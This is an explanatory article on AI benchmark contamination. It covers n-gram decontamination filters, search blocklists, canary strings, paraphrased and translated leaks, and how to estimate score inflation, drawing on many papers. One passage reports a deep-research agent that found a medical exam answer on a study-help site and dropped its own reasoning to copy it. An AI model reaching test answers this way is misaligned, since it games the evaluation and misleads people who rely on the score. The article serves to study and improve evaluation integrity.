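# Decontamination blocklists and what they can guarantee about AI benchmark scores

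## What it means for a benchmark score to be clean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to score AI models. A grader compares each of the model's responses with the answer key, and the developer publishes the percentage that are correct. Contamination is any way a model gets test questions or answers before or during the test. Decontamination is the work of preventing this. Developers remove test material from the training data, and they give the model's search tools a blocklist, which is a list of web addresses that the tools will not return during a test.

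A benchmark score is fully clean if it reflects the model's ability and leaked answers did not affect it. The checks that developers run establish narrower claims, which is mainly why it is difficult to show that a score is fully clean.

### From a score to a claim about ability

People mostly care about benchmark scores for what they suggest about a model beyond the test questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes benchmark results as an input to the company's decisions on deployment and safety. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report such results as if they were capabilities, so a model that does well on mathematics problems counts as able to reason mathematically.

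*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides this inference into four parts: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that authors draw from the result. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

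The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its creators could have chosen, and accuracy on the sample is informative because it predicts accuracy on the rest. Leaked items lose this predictive value. A model that has the answer to question 317 will probably get it right, but that success carries almost no information about the thousands of similar questions that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to sharing an exam's problems and solutions beforehand with students, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them.

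The leak doesn't have to contain a full answer. In one programming task that OpenAI examined, taken from the Python web toolkit Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. The model could have learned this from ordinary release notes, without training on any copy of the benchmark.

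### Four benchmarks and their exposure

Four benchmarks come up often in work on contamination. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects, plus a private set that its makers hold back to detect overfitting. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the open web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers usually report scores on the hardest 198, the Diamond subset. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. For each problem, the model must fix a bug or add a missing feature, and its change counts as correct if the project's tests then pass. The most quoted version, SWE-bench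 Verified, keeps 500 problems that software engineers had reviewed.

Two of these benchmarks, GPQA and HLE, were designed so that searching the web wouldn't help. GPQA's full name includes "Google-Proof", and skilled non-experts scored only 34% after more than 30 minutes each with unrestricted web access, compared with 65% for experts. HLE's submission rules also required non-searchable questions. Both benchmarks were search-resistant given what was on the web before their release, but once somebody posts the questions with their answers, a search for a question's wording can find them.

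SWE-bench never had that protection, because its answers are code changes that the projects had already merged in public. BrowseComp became exposed through use. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) lists papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations among the places where BrowseComp's questions and answers now appear.

### The two routes

The older of the two routes runs through training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define contamination by this route as a non-empty overlap between the training set and the test set:

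D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅

The overlap can arise at several stages. The web text used in the first, largest phase of training may include a benchmark file that the filters missed. Developers may later include benchmark items when they fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data. After release, users may type test questions into the product, which can expose them indirectly. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish overlap in the question text alone from overlap that includes the answer. In either case, the material affects the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that effect is present in every later test, whether or not the model has tools.

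The other route exists only when a model can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as retrieving clues about an answer that someone derived from the evaluation set itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Tongyi Deep Research, an AI agent that searches and reads web pages over many steps. While working on a medical exam question, the agent opened a page on the study-help site Chegg that contained the answer. It then dropped its own line of reasoning and adopted the answer on the page.

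Han and colleagues' condition about origin matters because finding facts on the web is otherwise legitimate, and is the skill BrowseComp tests. A chemistry page that explains a reaction is fair evidence for an HLE question about that reaction, but a copy of HLE that includes the answers is a leak. The distinction is not always this clear. Wang and colleagues also count retrieving the original article a question was based on as a milder form of contamination, so an evaluator who uses their definition will report more leaks than one who uses Han and colleagues'.

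A model tested with search tools can get a benchmark's answers from its training data or from the web, so it needs protection against both. Deleting the benchmark from the training data leaves the copies on the web, and blocking those copies does not remove answers already in the weights. A benchmark that appears after a developer has finished collecting training data cannot be in the weights, but an agent may find it online the next day. A model may also retain the contents of a page that its owner took down last year, if the model was trained before then.

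Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Mythos 5, describes the company's tests of the model, which it released to vetted partners that June. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on HLE without tools and 64.5% with web search, page fetching and code execution. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss HLE and had another model review all the transcripts, the full records of what the tested model searched, read and wrote. Neither measure applies to the 59.0% score. Both scores came from the same weights, so a leak in training could have raised both, while a leak through search could have raised only the 64.5%. The 5.5-point gap doesn't measure contamination, because legitimate searching and calculation also contribute to it.

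### How many points a leak adds

Knowing that some questions leaked does not settle how far the score is off. For that an evaluator needs the inflation, the number of points by which leaked answers raised it:

inflation = c × (accuracy on leaked questions with the leak − accuracy on the same questions without it)

Here c is the share of the benchmark's questions that leaked. The total score, with or without the leak, is a weighted average of the scores on leaked and unleaked questions. The unleaked questions contribute the same amount to both totals, so subtracting one total from the other cancels them and gives the formula.

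In an invented example, 50 of a test's 1,000 questions leaked, so c is 0.05. The model answers 95% of those 50 correctly, but would have answered 40% correctly without the leak. The leak therefore inflates its score by 0.05 × 55, or 2.75 points. On average, the model gets 47.5 of the leaked questions right instead of 20, and the extra 27.5 are 2.75% of the whole test.

A leak can inflate a score by no more than the share of questions leaked, so a 5% leak adds at most 5 points. The same leak adds less to a better model's score. A model that would have answered 90% of the leaked questions correctly unaided gains only a quarter of a point. Leaks can therefore change the order of models on a leaderboard even when every model had access to the same leaked questions.

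The formula compares accuracy on the same questions because leaked questions may be easier than the rest of the benchmark. Han and colleagues found that, on about 3% of HLE's questions, three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. They then blocked the site and repeated the affected questions. Across the benchmarks they studied, accuracy on those questions fell by roughly 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, and c is 3.4%, the inflation is about half a point. This estimate has errors in both directions. The agents could still reach copies on other sites during the second run, which lowers the estimate, and blocking the whole site also removed any legitimate help it offered, which raises it.

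The headline figure in Wang and colleagues' paper, an inflation of up to 4%, looks weaker in this light. It appears to come from 149 biomedical HLE questions. Tongyi Deep Research scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its search results showed no web address that suggested a benchmark or exam site. Comparing these scores relies on Wang and colleagues' stated assumption that the groups of questions were about equally hard. By their count, the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. Milder leaks may account for the rest of the gap, or the 77 questions may have been harder.

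Evaluators can rarely do the second run when the leak came through training data. They can't block a memory in the weights the way they can block a website, and retraining a large model without the leaked items costs too much to do as a routine check. They have to estimate the score without the leak by other means, which makes inflation from training harder to measure than inflation from search.

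Whether a given amount of inflation matters depends on how the score is used. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led the smaller o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points. Inflation of half a point would not change that ranking, but the 2.75 points in the invented case could reverse it.

### Four claims that "clean" can stand for

A developer who presents a score as clean may have evidence for any of these claims, which rise in strength:

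1. The model reached no listed source. Its search tools returned no address on the blocklist.
2. Nobody found matching text. A comparison of the test questions with the training data, or with the pages the model retrieved, turned up no copies.
3. Leaks did not materially inflate the score. Whatever the model saw, the effect is too small to matter for the use at hand.
4. The model has the ability that the benchmark's makers set out to measure.

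The claims are ordered by how much each would tell a reader about ability, but each claim does not necessarily include the one before it. A model can reach no listed source and still read the answer on a page that the list's compilers didn't know about. Wang and colleagues criticize detection by repository address for this reason, since it misses forums, question banks and educational sites. They add that it can also make the opposite error, because a repository page may contain the questions without the answers.

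A finding of no matching text is more relevant because it concerns content, but it covers only the texts someone compared and the kinds of match they looked for. A score can also be sound when matching text exists. Cheng and colleagues describe cases in which training and test data overlap but performance does not improve, and, like earlier researchers, they do not call these cases contamination. An evaluator who finds a copied question therefore has reason to measure how much it inflated the score, which may be close to zero.

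Even a score shown to be uninflated can fail to measure ability if the benchmark's tasks are broken, which filtering and blocking cannot fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because it seemed less contaminated. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details missing from the task description, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

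The ability a benchmark tests may also be narrower than readers suppose. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest a capacity for autonomous research. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

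Each of the usual procedures supports only some of these claims. Filtering training data by n-grams (short runs of consecutive words or word fragments) provides evidence about whether the data contains matching text. A search blocklist provides evidence about whether the model reached a listed source. Reviewing transcripts can link a retrieved page to a particular answer, which helps estimate inflation from search. Probing a finished model for memorised answers helps estimate inflation from training. Evidence for the claim about ability must come partly from how the benchmark's questions were chosen and whether the grading is correct.

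## Removing test questions from training data by text matching

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. The search ignores meaning, so it is fast enough to run over hundreds of millions of documents, and its mistakes are easy to predict.

### The procedure, step by step

The developer starts by collecting the benchmark's files and deciding which parts to protect. Many benchmarks have a training split that models may learn from, often a validation split for tuning, and a test split for the reported score. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues removed matches with every split because they scored some benchmarks partly on training questions. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models, the K2 Team at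 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence counted matches with the test split only for GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC.

Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the benchmark called ARC. In the first version of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic wrote that the only ARC-AGI-1 data it had trained the model on was the public training set. It had actually trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The corrected card gives scores on a semi-private set, which Anthropic did not train on. A text filter would have caught the problem only if somebody had added the public test puzzles to its blocklist.

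Next, the developer normalises both texts, typically by converting them to lower case and stripping the punctuation, so that a missing comma doesn't hide a copy. The developer then chooses n, the number of consecutive units that must be identical to count as a match. Some filters use words as units and others use tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At the usual rate of about three words to four tokens, 13 tokens are only about 10 words. Chinese needs its own rule because it has no spaces between words. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted each Chinese character as half a unit when they filtered a large collection of machine-written textbooks.

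The program then splits each benchmark item into overlapping n-grams (w − n + 1 of them for an item of w words) and stores each one in an index with a reference to its item. It indexes the benchmark rather than the training data because the benchmark fits in memory. Next, it reads through the training data and looks up the n-grams in the index. Nearly all of these lookups find no match, so the scan is fast.

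When a lookup succeeds, the program scores the overlap and compares the score with a threshold. The score might be, for example, the share of the question's words that the document contains. The developer can delete every document that reaches the threshold, or cut out only the matching passage. Cutting keeps the rest of a long document, but the rest may include the answer or a discussion of it. The K2 Team deletes the whole document. Tao and colleagues do the same, although their documents are books with a median length of about 44,000 tokens.

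### One question through a 13-gram filter

Suppose that a physics benchmark contains this invented question:

> A body continues in its state of rest or of uniform motion in a straight line unless a force acts on it. A 3 kg puck slides across frictionless ice at 4 metres per second. What net force keeps it moving?

The answer is "none". The question has 41 words and therefore 29 overlapping 13-grams. Three documents in the training data resemble it:

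| Document | Longest shared run | Shared 13-grams | Shared 8-grams | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post that copies the last two sentences and gives the answer | 19 words | 7 | 12 | Yes |
| The same post, with the speed changed to 5 metres per second | 9 words | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Textbook page that states the law in the same words but never mentions the puck | 22 words | 10 | 15 | No |

A filter that flags any shared 13-gram finds the first post. It misses the second, because the changed number splits the copied text into two runs of nine words. The answer doesn't depend on the speed, so the second post reveals as much as the first.

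The textbook page is a false positive. It shares 22 of the question's 41 words, while the forum post, which is the real leak, shares only 19, because the question opens with a standard statement of Newton's first law. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold high enough to keep the textbook page in the training data also keeps the forum post.

### Choosing n and the threshold

A smaller n catches more edited copies. An 8-gram filter would find four matches in the altered forum post, where the 13-gram filter found none. But a smaller n also produces more false positives, because short runs of words recur by chance. With n = 5, the phrase "which of the following is" counts as a match. The K2 Team raised n from its tool's default of 5 tokens to 8 to reduce such false positives.

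A high threshold can undo the benefit of a small n. Suppose a web page copies the whole puck question and changes only the speed. The question has 34 overlapping 8-grams, and the changed word breaks eight of them, so 26 (76%) still match. The K2 Team removes documents that score 0.85 or higher. Its tool gives rare n-grams more weight and also considers the answer, so its score would differ from this count, but one changed word can be enough to keep a nearly complete copy of a short question in the training data.

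Tao and colleagues went to the other extreme and removed any book that shared a single 13-gram with a test item. For the benchmarks they report, this removed 579 of 686,000 books, which held about 0.07% of the tokens. Many of those books probably contained no test question, but the loss was too small to matter. A developer cleaning a large collection can usually set a low threshold, because a false positive removes one document among millions, while a missed leak can affect the published score.

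False positives do more harm when evaluators use the same matches to estimate how much leaked questions inflate scores. To make this estimate, they leave the training data unchanged, mark the test questions that have matches, and compare scores with and without those questions. If they mark many clean questions as leaked, the inflation is harder to measure.

### GPT-3's rule and the ConTAM comparison

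The number 13 goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's researchers normalised the text and looked for shared n-grams, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark. They marked a test question as contaminated if they found one match. For PaLM, Google's researchers marked a question if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random 50-character strings from each question.

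Nobody had compared these rules systematically, so Singh and colleagues developed a method for doing so, which they called ConTAM. They reasoned that a good rule marks the questions on which a model actually benefited from the leak. Their measure of this benefit is the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the questions marked clean

They applied it to four ways of scoring overlap, on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. The puck question shows how the four differ, if the training data contains the textbook page and the unaltered forum post, n is 13 and each word counts as one token:

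- TOKEN-MATCH is the share of the question's tokens that lie in any matching n-gram. The two documents together cover all 41 words, so the score is 1.0, although neither document contains the whole question.
- NGRAM-MATCH is the share of the question's n-grams that match. Here it is 17 of 29, or 0.59.
- TOKEN-EXTEND resembles TOKEN-MATCH but lets a match continue past a few differing tokens. With n = 8 and one mismatch allowed, it would recover all 19 words of the altered post.
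- LONGEST-MATCH counts only the longest single run. That is the 22 words from the textbook, so the score is 0.54.

LONGEST-MATCH gave the best results overall, and it detected contamination in some cases where the other three did not. It avoids adding up fragments from unrelated documents, a practice that can make a question look leaked when it only contains common stock phrases. Singh and colleagues also found that using values of n above 8, or ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the training data, missed leaks on nearly every benchmark. They concluded that developers had often underestimated how much contamination raised their models' scores. Larger models generally gained more from leaked questions than smaller ones, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

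These results depend on the gain being a fair measure of benefit. But the gain compares scores on different questions, so a rule can also have a high gain because it marks questions that are easier than the rest. Questions about famous texts and well-known facts may be both easier and more likely to match something on the web. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis only establishes a correlation. Their case against large values of n is still plausible, because a small edit is more likely to break a longer run, but n = 13 remained common in 2026.

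### Whole sites, whole files and canary strings

A cruder filter, which needs no n-grams, excludes material by its source. The developer drops every page from a site that hosts the benchmark, or every file in the benchmark's code repository. This removes the original files, including the answer key, whatever their format, but it leaves questions that somebody has pasted elsewhere. It also removes any other useful data from that source. For SWE-bench, it would mean training a coding model without the public Python projects that the tasks come from.

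The other filter drops any document that contains an exact match for a canary string, usually a long random identifier. The benchmark's creators put this string in each of their files and ask developers not to train on documents that contain it. False positives are rare and are mostly pages that discuss the string itself. The filter misses any copy that has lost the string, such as a forum post that quotes one question or a converted dataset that keeps only the questions and answers.

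Routine cleaning of web text can also remove canary strings. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares web pages as training data, partly by deleting lines with fewer than two words. This step would delete a canary string on a line of its own but could leave the questions below it. A developer who relies on canary strings therefore has to search for them before cleaning the text.

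### Olmo 3's two-phase tool

Ettinger and colleagues developed decon, a matching tool that saves time in its initial detection phase by looking up only n-grams sampled at regular intervals in each document. If the sampled n-grams lie end to end, any copied run of at least 2n − 1 tokens must contain one of them. For n = 8, that is 15 tokens.

When a sampled n-gram matches, the cluster expansion phase begins. The tool moves outwards from the match in both directions and keeps track of which benchmark items continue to match. It drops an item only after 11 misses, so a few edited words don't end the search. It then calculates the overlap between the document and the item's question:

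O = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Rare n-grams have more weight than common ones. The tool also searches near the matching text for the item's answer and for its passage, if there is one. In an item with all three parts, the question normally contributes 0.7 of the score, the answer 0.2 and the passage 0.1. When the question is very short, the tool shifts some of its weight to the other parts. Short items also have to match more closely than long ones before the tool flags a document.

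This division into parts was a response to early failures. The first version of the tool missed leaks of SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, in which each item is a short question about a longer passage. Scoring the parts separately helps with such items and keeps the tool from flagging a document only because it shares a passage. The tool would still flag the textbook page in the puck example, because the familiar sentence is part of the question.

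Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on two late stages of training. Olmo 3 first learns from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. It then goes through midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that teaches it to handle long documents. Earlier research had suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so filtering these two stages seemed likely to give the most protection for the least work. But they contain only about 3% of the tokens, and a clean result for them does not show whether the model saw test questions earlier.

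Much of the contamination came from datasets that other researchers had published. One of them, Flan, consists of benchmark questions inserted into templates. Some sources contained complete validation or test splits.

Ettinger and colleagues came close to measuring inflation directly by running midtraining twice, once with the filtered data and once with the unfiltered data. Removing the matches substantially lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the leaked material. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after training on the filtered data. The developers of another open model, Marin, had seen the same result and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test.

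The drops on the other benchmarks probably overstate score inflation. The filter also removed matches with training splits, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the model lost legitimate training data too. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing that data from the effect of memorised test answers.

### A small share of documents, a larger share of questions

The K2 Team used a modified version of decon to scan its training data for 208 benchmarks. The most contaminated dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents. By the time of the report, the team had removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches and was still cleaning two more datasets. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. About 172,000 matches were nearly exact copies, scoring 0.95 or higher. Their share is high partly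 because the scan's threshold of 0.85 excludes most edited copies. The K2 Team states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

*K2-Horizon* removed matches for only 18 of the benchmarks, which it describes as the ones it reports results on. The 18 include AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, neither of which had any matches. They do not include HLE or SWE-bench Verified, although the paper also reports scores for both. Removing these matches therefore does not support those two scores, or any result a user gets on a benchmark outside the 18.

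Gowtham and colleagues also used decon, to check about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. They found matches in 243 documents, or about four in a million, and called this rate negligible. But those 243 documents matched 517 benchmark items, because one web page can reproduce many questions. For MMLU alone, 117 documents matched 322 items. If these are all different questions from MMLU's test set of about 14,000, then those 117 documents, about two in a million, cover 2.3% of the test.

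The share of questions leaked, c in the inflation formula, determines how much a leak can raise the score. A leak of this size could add up to 2.3 points on MMLU. Gowtham and colleagues' model scored 32.14% on MMLU, only 0.16 points more than a model trained on DCLM, a rival collection. They removed the 243 documents, but if they had left them in, a leak at a rate they considered negligible could have determined which model scored higher. In the extreme case, a single file with all 448 GPQA questions would be one document in 62 million and would expose the entire benchmark.

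The K2 Team's figures are hard to convert into a share of questions because each match is a pair of one document and one benchmark item. A question that occurs in 100 documents therefore adds 100 to the total. For one causal reasoning task, 32 documents produced 565 matches, but it is unclear how many different questions these include. Estimating c requires the number of distinct test questions that matched for each benchmark.

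Exact matching is also less reassuring in Gowtham and colleagues' system because one of the two classifiers that select training documents favours text that resembles the training examples of the same nine benchmarks. The filter removes exact and nearly exact copies of test questions, but the classifier makes the system more likely to keep documents with similar content in different words.

### Matches on a shared source passage

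Some benchmark items include text copied from other sources. BoolQ, for example, gives the model a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it. If the training data contains the page the passage came from, a filter will report a match even though the page includes neither the question nor the answer.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched samples of four training collections for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any sample. BoolQ had the most matches, with 11.25% of its items matching text in the sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Kim and colleagues point out that a match on a BoolQ passage can't reveal the answer, because the model receives the passage during the test anyway.

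They could not dismiss the matches for two other benchmarks, SciQ (4.91% of its items matched text in FineWeb-Edu) and MMLU (1.39%). Models trained on FineWeb-Edu also had the highest scores on both, so leaks may have contributed to those scores. All of these percentages are minimums for the full collections, because each sample had at most a million documents and a larger sample could only add matches.

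The same paper reports two tests of whether matches affect a result. Kim and colleagues studied a method that selects training documents whose vocabulary resembles a benchmark's. The method raised a small model's average accuracy by 4.13 points. Excluding the matched questions from the test changed the method's gains by at most 0.05 points. When they removed the matched documents and retrained the model, the gain fell to 3.40 points. Retraining is the more thorough check because a leaked document can also help with questions that the scan did not flag. But some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

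### What "0% overlap" means for agent tasks

A task for an AI agent includes more than a question. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) created 13,565 tasks to train agents that work through a computer's command line. Each task has a written description, a software environment with its files, and a program, called a verifier, that checks the result. To test for contamination, they looked for runs of 13 tokens that their task descriptions shared with those of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the easier Terminal-Bench Lite, and found 0.0% overlap with both.

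Zero overlap was likely whether or not any tasks were similar. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks from combinations of subject, skill, difficulty and type of user. If it had reproduced a benchmark task, it would probably have used new words. Ivison and colleagues checked six other datasets, and five of them also had 0.0% overlap with both benchmarks. They describe a larger n as a stricter test because it gives fewer false positives, but a larger n also makes a result of zero more likely.

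The comparison also left out the parts of a task most likely to contain an answer. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their own draft tasks, it judged that 10.9% had the answer or the tests in the starting environment. They repaired most of these and discarded the others. A description contains little information about such files, so the overlap check would still have reported 0% if a training task had reused a benchmark's verifier or solution under a new description.

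The figure applies to a limited set of scores, for two further reasons. Ivison and colleagues did most of their testing on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version, and did not check separately for overlap with it. They also started from an existing model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before their training and 29.6% afterwards. The overlap check covers only the tasks they added, so it offers some evidence that the 9.1-point gain didn't come from copied task descriptions, but none about how Qwen reached the first 20.5%.

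A more informative check would compare the verifiers, solution files and source files as well as the descriptions, and report each result separately. For tasks taken from public software projects, the developer could also compare project names and exact code versions, which would identify a reused task even if someone had completely rewritten its description.

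## Paraphrases, translations and look-alike questions that text matching misses

A text filter finds a leaked question only if the leak keeps the original's words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reword a GSM8K maths problem about a woman who bakes with some of her ducks' eggs and sells others. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest changes in the same way. The longest run of words that the two versions share is four ("muffins for her friends"), so neither a 13-gram filter nor an 8-gram filter finds a match.

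A training document that contains the reworded question and a worked solution still reveals the answer. A model that has memorised the solution only has to recognise the story in the test to reply "18". A German translation ("Janets Enten legen jeden Tag 16 Eier") shares little with the original except the name and the numbers, but a model that reads both languages can use the answer it learned in German on the English question. A 4-gram filter would catch the English rewording, but it would also flag a huge number of unrelated pages.

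### A 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased tests

Yang and colleagues were the first to show clearly how much such copies can raise a score. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU and GSM8K and the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. If an overlap check still matched a new version to its original, the model reworded it again. They then fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 2 family on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

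After training on paraphrased test questions, Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B, a related model for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Translated questions raised scores nearly as much. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version.

These are worst cases. For MMLU, the models trained on the rephrased test 16 times, whereas an accidental leak might put a few copies among trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that rewording doesn't make a copy harmless, but it doesn't measure how many points an ordinary leak adds.

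Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on three MMLU subjects, mixing 100 pairs of a question and its rephrasing with 100 random pairs for each subject. A 10-gram filter found none of the rephrased or translated questions. They also tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how similar two lists are. One embedding model found most of the English rewordings but missed nearly all the Chinese translations. A multilingual model could handle Chinese but found at most a dozen of the 100 reworded US history questions.

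Part of the problem was that no single similarity threshold suited every subject. Algebra questions resemble one another so much that a low threshold flags unrelated ones, but a threshold high enough to avoid this misses reworded sociology questions. Yang and colleagues got better results by using embeddings only to shortlist pairs of similar questions, then having GPT-4 read each pair. They found roughly 89% to 98% of the rephrased questions this way, depending on the subject and language, with no false positives.

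When they applied the method to public training data, they found rephrasings of 31 HumanEval tasks in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and of 21 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. These rephrasings need not have been copied from HumanEval. One HumanEval task, for example, is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, and any model asked to write beginners' exercises may produce the same one.

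### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search of about 260 GB of Olmo 3's public training data. This included a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the post-training data, which is used to turn the base model into an assistant. They call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

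Their main targets were two programming benchmarks. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and CodeForces of problems from programming contests. The search had three steps:

1. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters converted the training texts and the test questions into lists of numbers.
2. For each test question, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets that had the highest cosine similarity to it. From these they chose 100 per dataset, either the closest or a random sample.
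3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each pair and decided whether it was a duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

They found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP test question and for 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems. The single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so finding the other duplicates required a deeper search.

Both figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They sorted 2,350 of their pairs by type, and in 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts shared an algorithm but posed different problems. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate, a standard textbook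 exercise, asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The tasks are the same if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1.

About 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations into other programming languages. A question can have many duplicates, so we can't calculate from these shares how far the 76% and the 100% would fall under a narrower definition of a duplicate.

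Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, partly because the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. For MBPP, false positives also matter. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At a rate of 5%, it would flag about 25 of 500 unrelated pairs, and one flagged pair is enough to count a question as duplicated. The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed some of these errors. MBPP's exercises are also so simple that it wouldn't be surprising if nearly all of them had real duplicates.

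Existing filters caught few of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the published procedures for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and none removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the methods they tried combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The rates are low partly because some of the data had already passed through Olmo 3's own text filter, which may have removed the easiest matches, and because nobody designed these filters to catch a shared algorithm.

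The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. The developers have since fixed the error.

### Gains on questions that had no duplicate

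To measure how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" questions) and tested it on the original questions from both halves. One benchmark was MuSR, from which they used 250 long murder mysteries with two suspects each. The semantic duplicates of these mysteries kept the logic of the solution but changed the story. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for Olmo 3 to learn from.

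| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Similar texts that were not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 22.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |

For MuSR and ZebraLogic, which had several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table gives the kind with the highest accuracy on seen questions.

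On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, and it rose just as much on the half that had no duplicates in the training data. This undermines the usual ways of correcting a score, because the inflation formula and ConTAM's performance gain both assume that a leak doesn't affect the unleaked questions. After training on exact copies, Olmo 3 scored 87.6% on all of MuSR and 87.3% on the unseen half. ConTAM's measure would put the gain at the difference, 0.3 points, although the score had risen by 21.6 points.

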